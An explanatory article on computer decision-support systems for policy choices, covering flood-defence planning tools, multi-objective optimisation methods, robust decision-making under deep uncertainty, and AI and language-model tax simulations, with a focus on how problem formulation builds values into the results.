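# Decision-support systems for collective policy choices and the values built into their objectives

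## What is a decision-support system for policy, and who makes the decision?

A decision-support system is a computer system that calculates the consequences of possible choices and shows them to the people who will decide. Governments use such systems when there are too many combinations to work through by hand, such as when deciding which levees to build along a coast, when each school in a district should start, or how steeply to tax high incomes. A minister, a council or a legislature then makes the decision. Most of the disagreement about these systems is about how fully the computer's calculations can be separated from that decision.

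### The parts, in one small case

Suppose a town floods every few years and its council has £10 million for defences. The town is invented, but real systems have the same parts. Engineers propose three projects:

| Project | Cost | Flood damage avoided per year | Houses protected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wall for the harbour quarter (expensive houses) | £6m | £900,000 | 150 |
| Pumps for the mill quarter (cheap houses, close together) | £6m | £600,000 | 400 |
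| Restored wetland upstream | £4m | £300,000 | 100 |

A *decision variable* is something the analysts assume the decision-maker can set. This example has three, each a yes or a no, which makes eight possible plans. The last two columns come from a *simulator*, a model that predicts how people or natural systems would respond to a policy. This one predicts how deep the water would stand in each street, with and without each project. The *data* it needs are rainfall records, ground heights, and a register of buildings and their values. A *constraint* is a condition that every plan must meet. The budget is one, and it rules out any plan with both the wall and the pumps, which leaves six.

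To rank the six, the analysts need an *objective*, an aim such as "less flood damage", and an *objective function*, the formula that turns the aim into a score for the computer to maximise or minimise. If the score is damage avoided, the wall plus the wetland ranks first, with £1.2 million a year against £0.9 million for the pumps plus the wetland. If the score is houses protected, the pumps plus the wetland ranks first, with 500 houses against 250. Both scores are *proxies*, quantities that analysts measure in place of what people care about. Here, that is something like living safely in one's own home.

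The council may want to count both, which requires a *weight*, a number for how much one objective, or one person's gain, counts against another. If each protected house counts for *w* pounds a year, the two plans tie when *w* is £1,200 (the £300,000 gap in damage divided by the gap of 250 houses). The wall ranks higher below that value, and the pumps rank higher above it. The flood model cannot provide a value for *w*.

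The last part is the *display*, which might be a chart, a map or a website. The councillors look at it, listen to residents, perhaps ask for another run, and vote. They might, for example, ask for a run with a budget of £12 million. That is enough for both the wall and the pumps, and the combined plan beats each of the other two on both scores. So the quarrel between the two quarters came from the budget limit, which was entered into the computer as a fact although the council itself had set it.

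Louisiana has a full-sized version. The state's Coastal Protection and Restoration Authority (CPRA), which the legislature created after the hurricanes of 2005, keeps a 50-year, $50 billion plan for flood protection and for rebuilding lost land, and revises it every six years. Groves, Panis and Wilson (2021), in *Planning Tool Approach*, describe the software behind the 2023 plan: a database, an optimisation model and an interactive display. It had 141 levee and restoration projects to choose from, with a yes-or-no variable for building each one in years 1–20 or in years 21–50. Separate simulators estimated land loss, storm surge and damage for every year, under two scenarios in which the sea rises by 0.5 or 0.77 metres over the 50 years. Without its subscripts, the flood-risk half of the problem is:

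```
maximise   sum over projects of
           (w1 × dollar damage avoided + w2 × structural damage avoided) × I
subject to sum over projects of (cost × I) ≤ risk-reduction budget
```

*I* is 1 if the project is in the plan and 0 if it is not. Structural damage depends on how many buildings flood and how badly, regardless of their value. The restoration half maximises land area within a budget and the limits on sediment from each source. The planners meant to solve the problem once for each scenario, then raise the budgets step by step until the projects common to both solutions used up the original funding. Those common projects would form the "robust" plan.

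Groves and his co-authors deliberately left out of the formula much of what people on that coast care about. The database also covers shrimp and oyster habitat, historic properties, navigation and traditional fishing. But they doubted that anyone could interpret a single score made of tens of measures, or find weights to represent the whole range of stakeholders' views. So they put land and flood damage in the objective, and the other outcomes could be used as constraints or shown in the display.

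### One answer, a menu, or something to try out

The output of such a system can be a single recommendation. British appraisal of public spending produces one, although it follows a set of rules for officials and not a computer program. Under HM Treasury's *The Green Book (2026)* (2026), officials draw up a long list of options, cut it to a short list, estimate costs and benefits in pounds where they can, and identify "a single preferred option", which they put to politicians or other decision makers. Officials may not choose on the benefit-cost ratio alone, and must also consider effects they cannot price and how gains and losses fall on different groups.

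Other systems produce a set of options, and someone still has to choose one. HRSD, a wastewater utility in Virginia, had more than 60 flood-protection measures that it could take over 70 years. According to *An Optimized CIP*, a paper on the utility's investment planning, the optimisation developed thousands of schedules and ended with 180, each striking a different balance between three objectives, including low flood losses and spending in small steps. These schedules approximate the Pareto frontier, the set of options that cannot be improved on one objective without getting worse on another.

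A third design lets people build policies themselves and see their estimated effects. Planners for the Dutch programme Room for the River had a "Planning Kit" in which the user selects measures along the river and sees how far together they would lower flood levels, compared with the target. The kit mostly adds up the separate effects, which is crude hydraulics, but it lets people combine measures freely. Asselman, Van Der Most and Slager (2018), in *Experiences in developing and applying decision support systems*, report that a large and diverse group of stakeholders used it extensively and that the resulting investment programme finished within time and budget. They treat it as something of an exception. Reviews had found that most decision-support systems were used less than their builders intended, and the aim of such systems had gradually shifted from serving decision-makers towards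 involving stakeholders. FloodAdapt, a newer tool from the Dutch research institute Deltares, is meant to let non-experts test storms and defences "in minutes", according to Ecosyste.ms' *FloodAdapt* page. According to Deltares' *FloodAdapt Technical documentation*, the tool also automates the benefit calculation and can apply equity weights, so even a tool that lets users test their own policies has some built-in ways of scoring them.

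Louisiana's tool mixes the three. *Planning Tool to Support Louisiana's Decisionmaking on Coastal Protection and Restoration* (Groves, Sharon and Knopman, 2012) describes how the tool assembled groups of projects for the 2012 plan, for budgets from $20 billion to $100 billion, and how stakeholders and officials compared them before the state settled on one plan. In *Decision Support in a Changing and Contentious World*, Groves (2014) wrote that the agency used its models "not to define an optimal or best strategy" but to support discussion of the alternatives.

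All of these leave the action to people, unlike systems that carry out their own choices. For example, a computer controls the Maeslant storm-surge barrier near Rotterdam and closes its gates when the forecast water level passes a threshold, without a new human order. People made that decision too, but years earlier, when they set the threshold.

### Who can act, and when

Four parties are usually involved. Analysts build the simulator and write the formula. Officials commission the work, define its purpose and turn the results into a proposal. Elected decision-makers, or people they appoint, accept or reject the proposal. In Britain, HM Treasury's *The Green Book* (2022) identifies these decision-makers as ministers, board members of public bodies or local councillors. Residents live with the result and can speak when the other three parties give them the opportunity.

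The Government Analysis Function's *An Introductory Guide to Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis (MCDA)* (2024), written for British officials, divides the work among more roles. A "commissioner" owns the question, a "practitioner" runs the analysis, and an independent reviewer checks it. Subject experts advise on how well each option performs but should not express a preference in that role. Preferences come from "decision stakeholders", the only people whose views the practitioner formally elicits and puts into the model. Everyone else can influence the result only through them, so whoever chooses these stakeholders has a good deal of power over the outcome.

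People who take part earlier can also change more. Skinner (2023), in *Louisiana coastal agency unveils new master plan*, reported that the public stage of Louisiana's 2023 plan opened with a draft on 6 January. Comments ran until 25 March, with hearings in four cities. A revised draft was due before the agency's board on 19 April and the final plan before the legislature by 24 April. The draft already had its list of projects when comments opened. CPRA (2023) credits stakeholders and focus groups involved earlier with prompting the structural-damage measure, which changed the objective function itself.

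Politicians can overrule the analysis even after they have adopted it. The legislature passed the 2012 plan unanimously. One of its large projects was the Mid-Barataria diversion, a channel to carry Mississippi sediment into dying marshes. According to Biz New Orleans' *Louisiana Ends Mid-Breton Sediment Diversion*, the project was in the 2007, 2012 and 2017 plans. The state cancelled it in July 2025, after $618.52 million had been spent. The official reasons, given in CPRA's *State, Louisiana Trustee Implementation Group Announce Termination of Mid-Barataria Sediment Diversion Funding* (2025), were costs, permitting concerns and litigation. *‘He really turned the tide’* (Brook, 2025) reported that the project would have cost $3 billion and rebuilt more than 20 square miles of land, and that oyster growers cheered the governor for the decision.

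### Where the method came from

In the Second World War the British armed forces asked scientists to study questions such as how large a convoy should be and how deep a depth charge should explode. This work was called operational research (operations research in American usage), and its practitioners rarely had to argue about aims, since everyone wanted to lose fewer ships. In the 1960s the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, and the Pentagon under Robert McNamara widened the approach into systems analysis, which compared whole programmes by cost and effect. President Johnson ordered civilian agencies to adopt a related budgeting system in 1965, but civilian policy has no aim so widely shared.

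In the 1970s, for example, RAND worked with the Dutch government to compare three options for the Oosterschelde, a tidal estuary: leaving it open, closing it off with a dam, or fitting it with a storm-surge barrier, which the Netherlands later built. Abrahamse, Bigelow and colleagues (1977), in *Protecting an Estuary from Floods*, estimated the likelihood and severity of flood damage under each option. A companion RAND volume with the same title estimated how each would affect the abundance of the estuary's species. Neither estimate determines how much of that abundance is worth giving up for a given reduction in flood risk.

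Multi-criteria decision analysis, which developed from the 1960s onwards, addresses that problem directly. In its most common form, the analyst scores each option on each criterion, asks people to weight the criteria, and adds up the weighted scores. The result indicates what to choose if the decision-maker is consistent with preferences stated earlier. Danielson (2009), in *Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis for Complex Public Decisions*, argues that governments should use the method far more, as a complement to political judgement, because it makes the weights explicit. He says they seldom do because the method takes time and training, many rulebooks require cost-benefit analysis instead, and a politician with a favoured project may not want the trade-offs on paper. For spending decisions, Britain allows the method only at the long-list stage.

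AI has mostly been added to the search and the simulator. *Optimising Urban Flood Resilience* (Mckenna, Iliadis and Glenis, 2026) combines a detailed flood model with an evolutionary algorithm to plan blue-green infrastructure, meaning measures such as ponds and planted ground that hold back storm water. The algorithm is a search method that keeps the better designs from each round, varies them and tests them again. Other tools learn the simulator from data. These methods can search far more plans than an analyst with a spreadsheet could. The people who write the objectives still decide what makes one design better than another.

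### What is already decided when people choose

Researchers call the choice of objectives, decision variables, constraints and measures, made before any computing starts, the *problem formulation*. Louisiana is unusually open about its own. The 2012 and 2017 plans measured flood risk in dollars, and Groves and colleagues concede that this favours projects protecting expensive houses over projects that may protect more houses of lower value. For 2023 the agency added structural damage, and an official told the board that the two measures had equal weight. This weighting is a choice, like *w* in the invented town. It may well be a reasonable one, and the official presented it as an answer to earlier criticism over equity.

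The choice of which years to count may be a more telling example, because hardly anyone would think of it as a question of values. The 2017 tool scored restoration projects only on their effects in years 20 and 50, so a project's score depended partly on when its benefits peaked. The 2023 tool instead averaged land area over all 50 years. But an average could favour a plan whose gains had vanished by year 50, so the planners added a constraint on land in the final decade. Each version builds in a judgment about how much the people of year 50 should count against those of year 10, and the finished list of projects does not show which version produced it.

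The pattern also appears outside Louisiana. HM Treasury's *Green Book Review 2025* (2025) found that British business cases typically address how best to undertake a project, not which project would be right for improving an area's growth. Deltares reports that Sien Kok's research on river management, including the value of nature in cost-benefit analysis, found that how planners assess plans strongly determines which measures come out as "best". Within Louisiana, Molloy, Nost and Bledsoe studied how the state's plan distributes risk and concluded that it creates "winners and losers".

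In all these cases people make the final choice, and the Mid-Barataria cancellation suggests that they have real power to do so. But before they choose, someone decides what counts as a good outcome and what to measure. It is unclear how much that decision determines the final choice.

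## How does a computer map the possible choices?

Once the analysts have fixed the objectives, decision variables and constraints, the computer searches the options that remain. The invented town had eight possible plans, few enough to check by hand. Louisiana had 141 projects, and if the state can build each one early, late or not at all, there are more than 10^67 combinations before the budget rules any out. No computer can check them all, so the software has to search selectively, and how it searches can affect which options people see.

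### Dominance and the Pareto frontier

The search starts from a comparison that hardly anyone would dispute. One plan *dominates* another if it is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one. For objectives such as cost and flooding, which should be as low as possible, the definition is:

```
x dominates y if   f_i(x) ≤ f_i(y)  for every objective i
              and  f_j(x) < f_j(y)  for at least one objective j
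```

A plan is *efficient* if no other feasible plan dominates it. The efficient plans together make up the Pareto frontier.

Take three flood plans, again invented:

| Plan | Cost (£ million) | Homes flooded per decade |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 90 |
| B | 60 | 60 |
| C | 90 | 10 |

None of them dominates another, so all three are on the frontier. Suppose a fourth plan, D, costs £70 million and leaves 65 homes flooding. B is cheaper and leaves fewer homes flooding, so the analysts can drop D without asking anyone how much keeping a home dry is worth.

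That is safe only if cost and flooding are all that matter. Suppose B would destroy a riverside park and D would spare it. If the analysts add parkland as a third objective, B no longer dominates D. Each extra objective is another on which a plan can outperform its rivals, so the share of efficient plans can grow with the number of objectives, as *Ordering Is Not Deciding* (2026) notes. *What Lies beyond the Pareto Front?* (Osika, Zatarain Salazar and colleagues, 2023), a survey of ways to help people use these results, says that five objectives can leave hundreds of plans. *ParetoChat* (Ceyhan, 2026) used test problems in which the computer picks items under a weight limit, much as a council picks projects under a budget. Even with only three objectives, the frontiers averaged about 4,900 plans.

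Shortening the list beyond what dominance allows requires a judgement about how much one objective matters relative to another. People can make that judgement before, during or after the search.

### The weighted sum

The simplest method has people judge first, by weighting the objectives as in multi-criteria decision analysis. The computer then finds the plan with the lowest weighted total. (What the weights mean morally is a separate question.) Let *w* be the weight on cost, somewhere between 0 and 1, and 1 − *w* the weight on flooded homes. The three plans then score:

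```
A:  10w + 90(1 − w)  =  90 − 80w
B:  60w + 60(1 − w)  =  60
C:  90w + 10(1 − w)  =  10 + 80w
```

B scores lower than A only if 60 < 90 − 80*w*, which means *w* is below 0.375, and lower than C only if 60 < 10 + 80*w*, which means *w* is above 0.625. No weight meets both conditions, so the computer never picks B. It picks C when *w* is below 0.5 and A when *w* is above 0.5. At exactly 0.5, A and C tie at 50, while B scores 60. An analyst could try a thousand weights, see only A and C, and tell the council in good faith that there was no middle option. Measuring cost in thousands of pounds would not help, because changing the units only rescales the weights.

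The reason is visible on a chart of cost against flooding, where a straight line from A to C passes through the point at £60 million and 40 flooded homes. B costs the same but floods 60 homes, so it lies on the worse side of the line. In effect, the weighted sum compares B with a blend of three-eighths of A and five-eighths of C, although nobody can build such a blend. *An Extension of the Non-Inferior Set Estimation Algorithm for Many Objectives* (2023) gives the general rule. If the problem is convex, which roughly means that blends of feasible plans are also feasible, every efficient plan can be reached with some set of weights. Otherwise, there can be efficient plans that no weights reach. Plans made up of yes-or-no projects are a typical non-convex case.

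Skipping B is reasonable if the council would always pay the same amount to keep one more home dry, because either A or C is then better. But many people care more about avoiding a very bad result on one objective than about improving a good one. Ceyhan represents such preferences by squaring each plan's distance from the best available value on each objective, here £10 million and 10 homes. With equal weights, A and C each get a penalty of 80², or 6,400, while B gets 50² + 50², or 5,000, and comes first. If the analysts had searched with a weighted sum, a council with these preferences would never see its favourite plan.

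Systems already in use have this limitation too. Ceyhan's employer, the delivery company Just Eat Takeaway, assigns couriers with software that accepts only weighted sums or a strict order of priorities. Louisiana's formula caps spending but uses a weighted sum of its two damage measures, so it could in principle miss a plan that did moderately well on both.

### Capping all but one objective

The *constraint method* avoids the problem. The analysts choose one objective to minimise and cap each of the others. If they cap cost at £70 million, C is excluded. The computer then compares flooding under A (90 homes) and B (60 homes) and selects B.

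The analysts find the whole frontier by changing the cap and solving the problem again each time. The answer is A with caps of £10 million to £50 million, B with caps of £60 million to £80 million, and C with a cap of £90 million. This method works in general. *Novel insights into Pareto fronts in multiobjective topology optimization* (2026), a paper on engineering design, states the theorem that every efficient plan is the best one under some set of caps.

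The method has its own minor flaw. Suppose a plan B2 also floods 60 homes but costs £65 million. Under a £70 million cap, B and B2 tie on flooding, and the computer may return B2 even though B dominates it. Analysts usually fix this by adding a very small cost penalty to the objective to break ties.

The larger drawback is computing time. *Pareto Optimization or Cascaded Weighted Sum* (2022) points out that the constraint method solves several problems for each efficient plan, while the weighted sum solves one. Each added objective also multiplies the combinations of caps to run. With five objectives and ten possible caps on four of them, there are 10,000 combinations. An analyst short of time may run only a few, and running only a cap of £50 million would miss B again.

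So whether the council hears about B, the compromise, depends on the search method, even though the plans, costs and flood estimates stay the same. A search can leave B out without anyone having decided against it.

### Evolutionary search

Evolutionary algorithms can search for the whole frontier in one run. In their flood tool, Mckenna and colleagues divide a city into zones and write each design as a string of ones and zeros that the algorithm can vary. A one marks a zone that gets a feature such as permeable paving. Forty zones would allow about 1.1 trillion designs, and each design the algorithm tries requires its own flood simulation.

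The most widely used algorithm of this kind is NSGA-II. *Batched Data-Driven Evolutionary Multi-Objective Optimization Based on Manifold Interpolation* (2021) sets out its steps, which with a population of 100 designs look like this:

1. Generate 100 designs and simulate each one.
2. Make 100 new designs by splicing together parts of existing ones (crossover) and changing a few digits at random (mutation).
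3. Sort all 200 into layers. The first layer contains every design that no other design in the pool dominates. Set those aside, and the designs that nothing now dominates form the second layer, and so on.
4. Fill the next generation from the first layer downwards until it has 100 designs. If only part of a layer fits, keep the designs with the most empty space around them on the chart of objectives, so that the survivors stay spread out.
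5. Go back to step 2, and stop when the time runs out or the results stop improving.

B would go into the first layer beside A and C, because the sorting uses no weights. But the result is an approximation, and the algorithm may never evaluate some of the efficient designs. Mckenna and colleagues wrote their own algorithm to limit the number of simulations and checked it against an exhaustive search of a small problem. On a realistic problem, they could only compare it with other algorithms.

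Having many objectives also causes problems here, because hardly any design dominates another. Nearly all of them are then in the first layer, and the spacing rule in step 4 determines most of the selection. *A Crowding Distance That Provably Solves the Difficulties of the NSGA-II* (2024) proposes a different spacing rule for this reason.

### Plans that cost slightly more than the cheapest

All these methods discard plans according to the objectives on the list. If an energy model minimises cost and nothing else, it discards a plan that costs 3% more and spares a valley from wind turbines. *Modelling to generate alternatives* is a way to recover such plans. The analysts first find the lowest possible cost, *f\**. Then they turn cost into a constraint, with some slack *ε*, and give the computer a new objective:

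```
minimise    sum over chosen variables of (w_i × x_i)
subject to  f(x) ≤ (1 + ε) × f*
```

The *x*ᵢ are decision variables such as the amount of wind or solar power. Setting *ε* to 0.1 and putting a weight of 1 on wind alone gives the plan with the least wind power among those costing at most 10% more than the cheapest. A weight of −1 gives the plan with the most. Repeating this with other variables and other amounts of slack produces very different plans with similar costs. Modelers hope that some of these plans do well on things the model leaves out.

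That is only a hope, since the modeller picks which variables to vary. People then have to make sense of hundreds of plans. In *Value-focused modelling to generate alternatives*, Bergup, Finke and colleagues (2026) tried to address both difficulties at Ruhr University Bochum in Germany. The campus uses about as much energy as 12,000 households, and the university aims to cut its greenhouse gas emissions to zero by 2045.

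The researchers first asked 16 people, including university managers, student and staff representatives, the state agency that owns the buildings, energy companies and a climate group, what a good energy supply should achieve. They used the interviews to define 11 measurable objectives, including running costs, investment, exposure to price swings, space taken up on campus and the number of lorries delivering fuel. For most of the objectives, they identified the technologies that raise the measure and those that keep it low. The computer then maximised or minimised those groups of technologies while allowing costs to rise by 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% or 30%. This search and a conventional one, which varied one technology at a time, produced 691 plans in total. The search based on people's objectives gave a clearly wider range than the conventional search on investment, staffing, technical difficulty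 and campus space. On most of the other measures, the conventional search covered nearly the same range.

Twelve of the 16 then gave their preferences in a second interview, two of them jointly, which made 11 sets. They weighted the objectives and also said whether a very good score on one could make up for a poor score on another. Mostly they thought it could not, or not fully, and so rejected what a weighted sum implies. The researchers therefore scored each plan with:

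```
V = ( sum of w_j × v_j^γ )^(1/γ)
```

Here *v*ⱼ is the plan's score on objective *j*, from 0 to 1. If *γ* is 1, the formula is a weighted sum. The researchers set *γ* at 0.2, which makes a poor score much harder to offset. For the three flood plans, each objective can be scored from 0 for the worst plan to 1 for the best, with equal weights. A weighted sum then gives A and C 0.5 each and B 0.375. With *γ* at 0.2, A and C fall to 0.03 and B stays at 0.375.

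The cheapest plan ranked between about 50th and 200th out of 691, depending on whose preferences the researchers applied. It was in the top 10% for only three of the 11 sets of preferences, and no plan was in the top 10% for all of them. These ranks probably overstate the disagreement. Many plans had nearly the same score, so a small difference in score could lower a plan's rank by dozens of places. A plan's rank also depends on how many similar plans the search happened to produce.

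The plans' components are more informative than their ranks. Every plan in anyone's top 10% used a deep geothermal plant and waste heat from the university's data centre, both at full capacity. The geothermal plant needs a large investment, but both sources have low running costs and do well on the environmental measures. The conflict was about how to supply the rest of the heat. Two people worried most about price swings, and their best plans used little electricity for heating and more wood pellets. Another put a high weight on investment costs and got plans with far more biomethane, since the boilers are cheap to buy. People with similar rankings did not come from the same part of the university, so inviting one representative per department might have missed this division.

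Bergup and colleagues suggest a joint workshop as the next step, which seems right, because 11 sets of preferences can show where people disagree but cannot resolve the disagreement. The model also did not cover technical reliability, which several people named as important. Others suggested a heat store or waste heat from a nearby sewage works, but the researchers left these out for lack of data. The energy companies took part only in the first round.

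### Reading a long menu

Ranking the plans in this way takes two interviews with each person. Most of the methods that Osika and colleagues survey use charts instead. A common one is the parallel coordinates plot, which has a vertical axis for each objective and a line across the axes for each plan. It shows all the plans and objectives at once, but with hundreds of plans the lines become tangled. Scatter plots of two objectives at a time are easier to read, but covering every pair takes six plots for four objectives and 45 for ten. In an experiment cited in the survey, Dy and colleagues found a limit to how many dimensions a person can consider together.

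Other methods reduce what people have to look at. Clustering groups similar plans, so that someone can choose a group first and then a plan within it. Decision trees produce rules that separate preferred plans from the rest. A computer can also pick a small set of plans to represent the whole frontier, an approach that *Picking a Representative Set of Solutions in Multiobjective Optimization* (2025) studies using the theory of collective choice. The selection rule affects which plans people see. For example, a rule that picks the two plans furthest apart would show the council A and C.

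Osika and colleagues say that little is known about what decision-makers need. They found that most tools assume an expert user, that much of the work rests on researchers' guesses or anecdotes, and that it is still largely unclear how to help a body such as a city council.

*CONSENSUS Project* (Tserpes, 2015) describes an earlier trial, an online game about biofuel and road-funding policy that 53 people played 241 times. Players understood at once how to rank objectives by importance. They found it much harder to choose among the resulting policies, and ended up comparing the shapes of charts. The players came largely from the project's own networks, so the general public might well have struggled more. Ranking objectives is not a safe substitute for choosing among policies. If cost strictly comes first, the answer is plan A, and if flooding comes first, it is plan C.

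A more thorough test came ten years later. *Exploring near-optimal energy systems with stakeholders* (Vågerö, van Greevenbroek et al., 2025) computed 56,050 energy systems for Longyearbyen, a remote Arctic town on Svalbard that is giving up coal. In March 2024, 126 residents, about 5% of the population, used five sliders to set investment in wind, solar, imported green fuel, heat storage and hydrogen. The sliders allowed only systems that would meet demand, and the screen showed how each move changed the cost, emissions and other effects. For every measure except the price of heat, residents who said they cared about it chose systems that did better on it, on average, than those who did not. So people could navigate a very large set of options in 5 to 20 minutes.

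It is less clear whether residents understood what they were choosing. The median design cost 91% more than the cheapest, but when asked directly, the median resident would accept only 15% more. Some may have assumed that the Norwegian government would pay, since it already subsidises the town heavily. Everyone also started from the same arbitrary design, which may have influenced their final choices. Some asked for options that were not available, including nuclear power, a return to coal and using less energy. No comparison group was given a short menu of well-chosen plans, so the study cannot show that the sliders worked better than such a menu would have.

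A system can also ask for a reaction and search again instead of showing a menu. In *reference-point* methods, people name the levels they would like to reach and the computer looks for efficient plans close to them. Ceyhan added a language model to such a search so that users could type requests such as "is there anything in between?" A language model with a hidden scoring formula played the users in the tests. In the tests with squared penalties, these simulated users looked at five to seven plans on average, compared with nine to 25 with two established methods, but they ended up with somewhat worse plans. With three objectives, the final choice fell short of the best by 3.3% of the range between the best and worst efficient plans, compared with 0.7% for the reference-point method. Because the users were simulated, the results are weak evidence of how a councillor would get on.

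### When people disagree about the future

The discussion so far takes the simulator's numbers as given. Often the parties disagree about those numbers, or about how likely different futures are, which researchers call *deep uncertainty*. *Robust decision-making*, which researchers at RAND did much to develop, is a way of working without that agreement. Analysts simulate each candidate policy in hundreds or thousands of possible futures, without assigning probabilities to those futures. They then look for the conditions under which each policy fails, try to improve the policy, and test it again.

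Suppose the town's council adds up building costs and flood damage over the life of each plan, and its engineers disagree about how much worse the floods will get. The figures are invented and are in £ million. A plan's *regret* in a given future is its total cost minus that of the cheapest plan in that future.

| Plan | Total cost, small increase | Total cost, large increase | Regret, small increase | Regret, large increase |
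|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 200 | 0 | 95 |
| B | 70 | 110 | 30 | 5 |
| C | 100 | 105 | 60 | 0 |

A council that wants to minimise its greatest possible regret would choose B, whose greatest regret is £30 million, compared with £95 million for A and £60 million for C. A council that looks only at the worst possible cost would choose C, which costs £5 million less than B in the bad future but £30 million more in the good one. *Modeling Uncertainty in Integrated Assessment Models* (2025) describes both rules for climate policy and finds the worst-case rule often too conservative. Choosing a definition of "robust" is therefore also a choice of values.

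The table can also narrow the dispute between the engineers. Plan A has the lowest average cost if the chance of a large increase is below 25%, plan C if it is above about 86%, and plan B if it is in between. An engineer who puts the chance at 30% and one who puts it at 80% can therefore both recommend B without settling their disagreement.

Climate policy has the same problem on a larger scale, because the models that link the economy to the climate differ in their basic structure. *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions* (2026) applied robust decision-making across several of these models and found that it favours faster cuts in emissions. *Decision Theory with Degree of Membership in the State Space* (2026) describes how Manski, Sanstad and DeCanio used the regret rule, assuming that one of six prominent climate models is correct.

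But all six could be wrong, and *Decision Theory with Degree of Membership in the State Space* suggests leaving room for a further, unspecified possibility. Any list of futures has the same problem. Someone has to decide which quantities to vary and how far, and Osika and colleagues report that experts often disagree about those ranges. Running more futures takes more computing time and does not help if the simulator makes the same error in all of them.

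## What does AI add to the mapping, and how far can its forecasts be trusted?

The effects of most policies are harder to forecast than floods because people react to policy. When a government raises a tax, some people work less, retire early or shift income into another year, and a useful forecast has to include these reactions. Economists usually estimate them from past data. Robert Lucas objected in 1976 that these estimates can fail when policy changes, because the data show how people behaved under the old policy. One possible way around this problem is to use AI to build an artificial population that reacts to each new policy, and to test policies on it.

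### A tax schedule learned by trial and error

Zheng, Trott and colleagues built the founding example at Salesforce, an American software company (*The AI Economist*, 2020), and developed it further in a second study with the same main title (2021). Their economy is a small grid with wood and stone on it. Four or ten simulated workers gather these materials and earn coins by selling them or building houses with them. Some workers earn much more per house than others. In each simulated year, a planner sets a tax rate for each income bracket, and the simulation shares the revenue equally among the workers.

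Each worker tries to maximise this utility:

```
u = (C^(1−η) − 1) / (1−η) − L
```

*C* is the worker's coins after tax, *L* is the labour done so far, and *η* controls how quickly extra coins lose their value. If *η* is 0.5, for example, 21 more coins add 6 units of utility for a worker who has 4 coins and only 2 units for a worker who has 100. A job is worth doing if the coins add more utility than the labour takes away.

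The planner has one of two objectives. The first is the workers' average utility, weighted by the inverse of each worker's pre-tax income, so someone earning 10 coins counts ten times as much as someone earning 100. The second is equality multiplied by productivity. Equality runs from 0, when one worker has all the coins, to 1, when everyone has the same number, and productivity is the total number of coins the economy produces. The second objective ignores how much effort workers put into earning their coins.

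The workers and the planner both learn by reinforcement, in which a neural network tries out actions and training makes those that led to higher rewards more likely. Training both at once is difficult because whenever the planner changes the taxes, the workers' learned behaviour is no longer the best response, and a good tax schedule can look bad until they adapt. Zheng and his co-authors therefore staggered the training. The workers first learned with low labour costs and no taxes, then with a wide range of random taxes, and the planner began to optimise only after that.

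The main comparison was with a formula by the economist Emmanuel Saez for the best tax rate on the next coin a person earns:

```
rate = (1 − G) / (1 − G + a × e)
```

*G* is how much society values an extra coin for people above that income, compared with an extra coin for the average person. The number *a* describes how quickly high incomes become rarer, and the elasticity *e* is how strongly people's income responds to tax. In a simple test economy, where each worker made one decision and nobody traded, the learned taxes closely matched the formula's, as expected.

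The learned taxes did better in the trading economy. With four workers, they beat the Saez taxes by 8% on income-weighted utility and by 12% on equality times productivity. With ten workers, the gains were 2% and 8.6%. The 2020 version had reported a 16% gain on equality times productivity. The gains were smaller with more workers, though it would be rash to extrapolate from four and ten workers to a country.

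Zheng and colleagues attribute the gains to the way workers affect one another. When the planner raised the rate on incomes of 204 to 510 coins, the most skilled builder bought less wood and stone. Prices fell, and the two least skilled workers earned less, although their own incomes were far below that bracket. The Saez formula assumes that each person responds independently. A standard regression on the simulated data gave an elasticity of 0.87, but the formula produced the best results with a value of about 3. If *G* is 0.5 and *a* is 2, the formula gives a tax rate of 22% with an elasticity of 0.87 and 8% with an elasticity of 3. The reported gains are over the Saez taxes with the best elasticity, so the comparison was fair.

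In the four-worker economy, the learned schedule had its highest rates on incomes between 39 and 160 coins and lower rates on either side, whereas the American federal schedule rises with income and the Saez schedule fell. When water divided the map, the best rates also depended on which workers lived on the side with more resources. The 2020 version had a higher top rate than the baselines, while the 2021 version kept the top rate low. The researchers write that they cannot give an intuitive explanation for these schedules. This is a serious weakness for decision support, because a minister could show parliament that a schedule scored well but could not say why someone on 100 coins should face a higher rate than someone on 300.

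Such a schedule also encourages tax avoidance, which the workers discovered without instruction. Suppose the rate is 60% between 39 and 160 coins and 10% on all other income (the rates are invented). A worker who earns 160 coins in each of two years pays 153 in tax. A worker who earns the same total, but as 20 in one year and 300 in the next, pays 92.5, because only one year's income reaches the 60% bracket. The learned taxes kept their advantage despite this avoidance, since the planner had trained on workers who did it.

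In 2020, Zheng and colleagues also tested their taxes on people, whom they paid to play the game through Amazon's online job marketplace. The learned schedule did better than the Saez one on income-weighted welfare but only about as well on equality times productivity. So the 16% gain found with simulated workers did not carry over to people. According to the 2021 study, the method escapes Lucas's objection because the workers adapt to every new policy. The simulated workers do adapt, but they may not do so as people would. The researchers warn that their conclusions "are not meant to be applied to any specific real-world economies".

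### Language models as taxpayers

Simulated workers who gather wood on a grid have no job titles, families or opinions about the government. Two projects from 2025 tried to make simulated taxpayers more lifelike by having language models play them.

*LLM Economist* (Karten, Li and colleagues, 2025) simulates 100 workers with earning power drawn from American census survey data. Each has an age, a gender, an occupation and a short biography, and chooses how many hours to work each week. The workers and the tax planner run on copies of the same small model, Llama-3.1-8B. The planner receives past tax schedules and their welfare scores and proposes changes to the seven federal brackets, with 128 steps between changes so that the workers' choices can settle. The score is again utility weighted by inverse income. In the main experiment, workers also lose utility if they are dissatisfied with the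 taxes, and the researchers set this penalty so that a mismatch of one bracket would halve utility.

The planner's schedule raised welfare by 93% over current federal rates. Karten and his co-authors write in their abstract that the planner improves on Saez taxes, but their main comparison shows the reverse: a Saez-style schedule raised welfare by 114%. The Saez search did have a head start, because it began from the planner's own solution. (In other runs the workers elected a new planner every year, and some of the winners did better for a while.)

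Neither percentage is strong evidence about real taxpayers. The penalty is so large that a tax schedule can nearly double some workers' utility just by satisfying them, and what satisfies them depends partly on the biographies. One entrepreneur's prompt includes the claim that higher taxes "feel like a punishment for success", so that worker's objections to higher taxes largely reflect the prompt.

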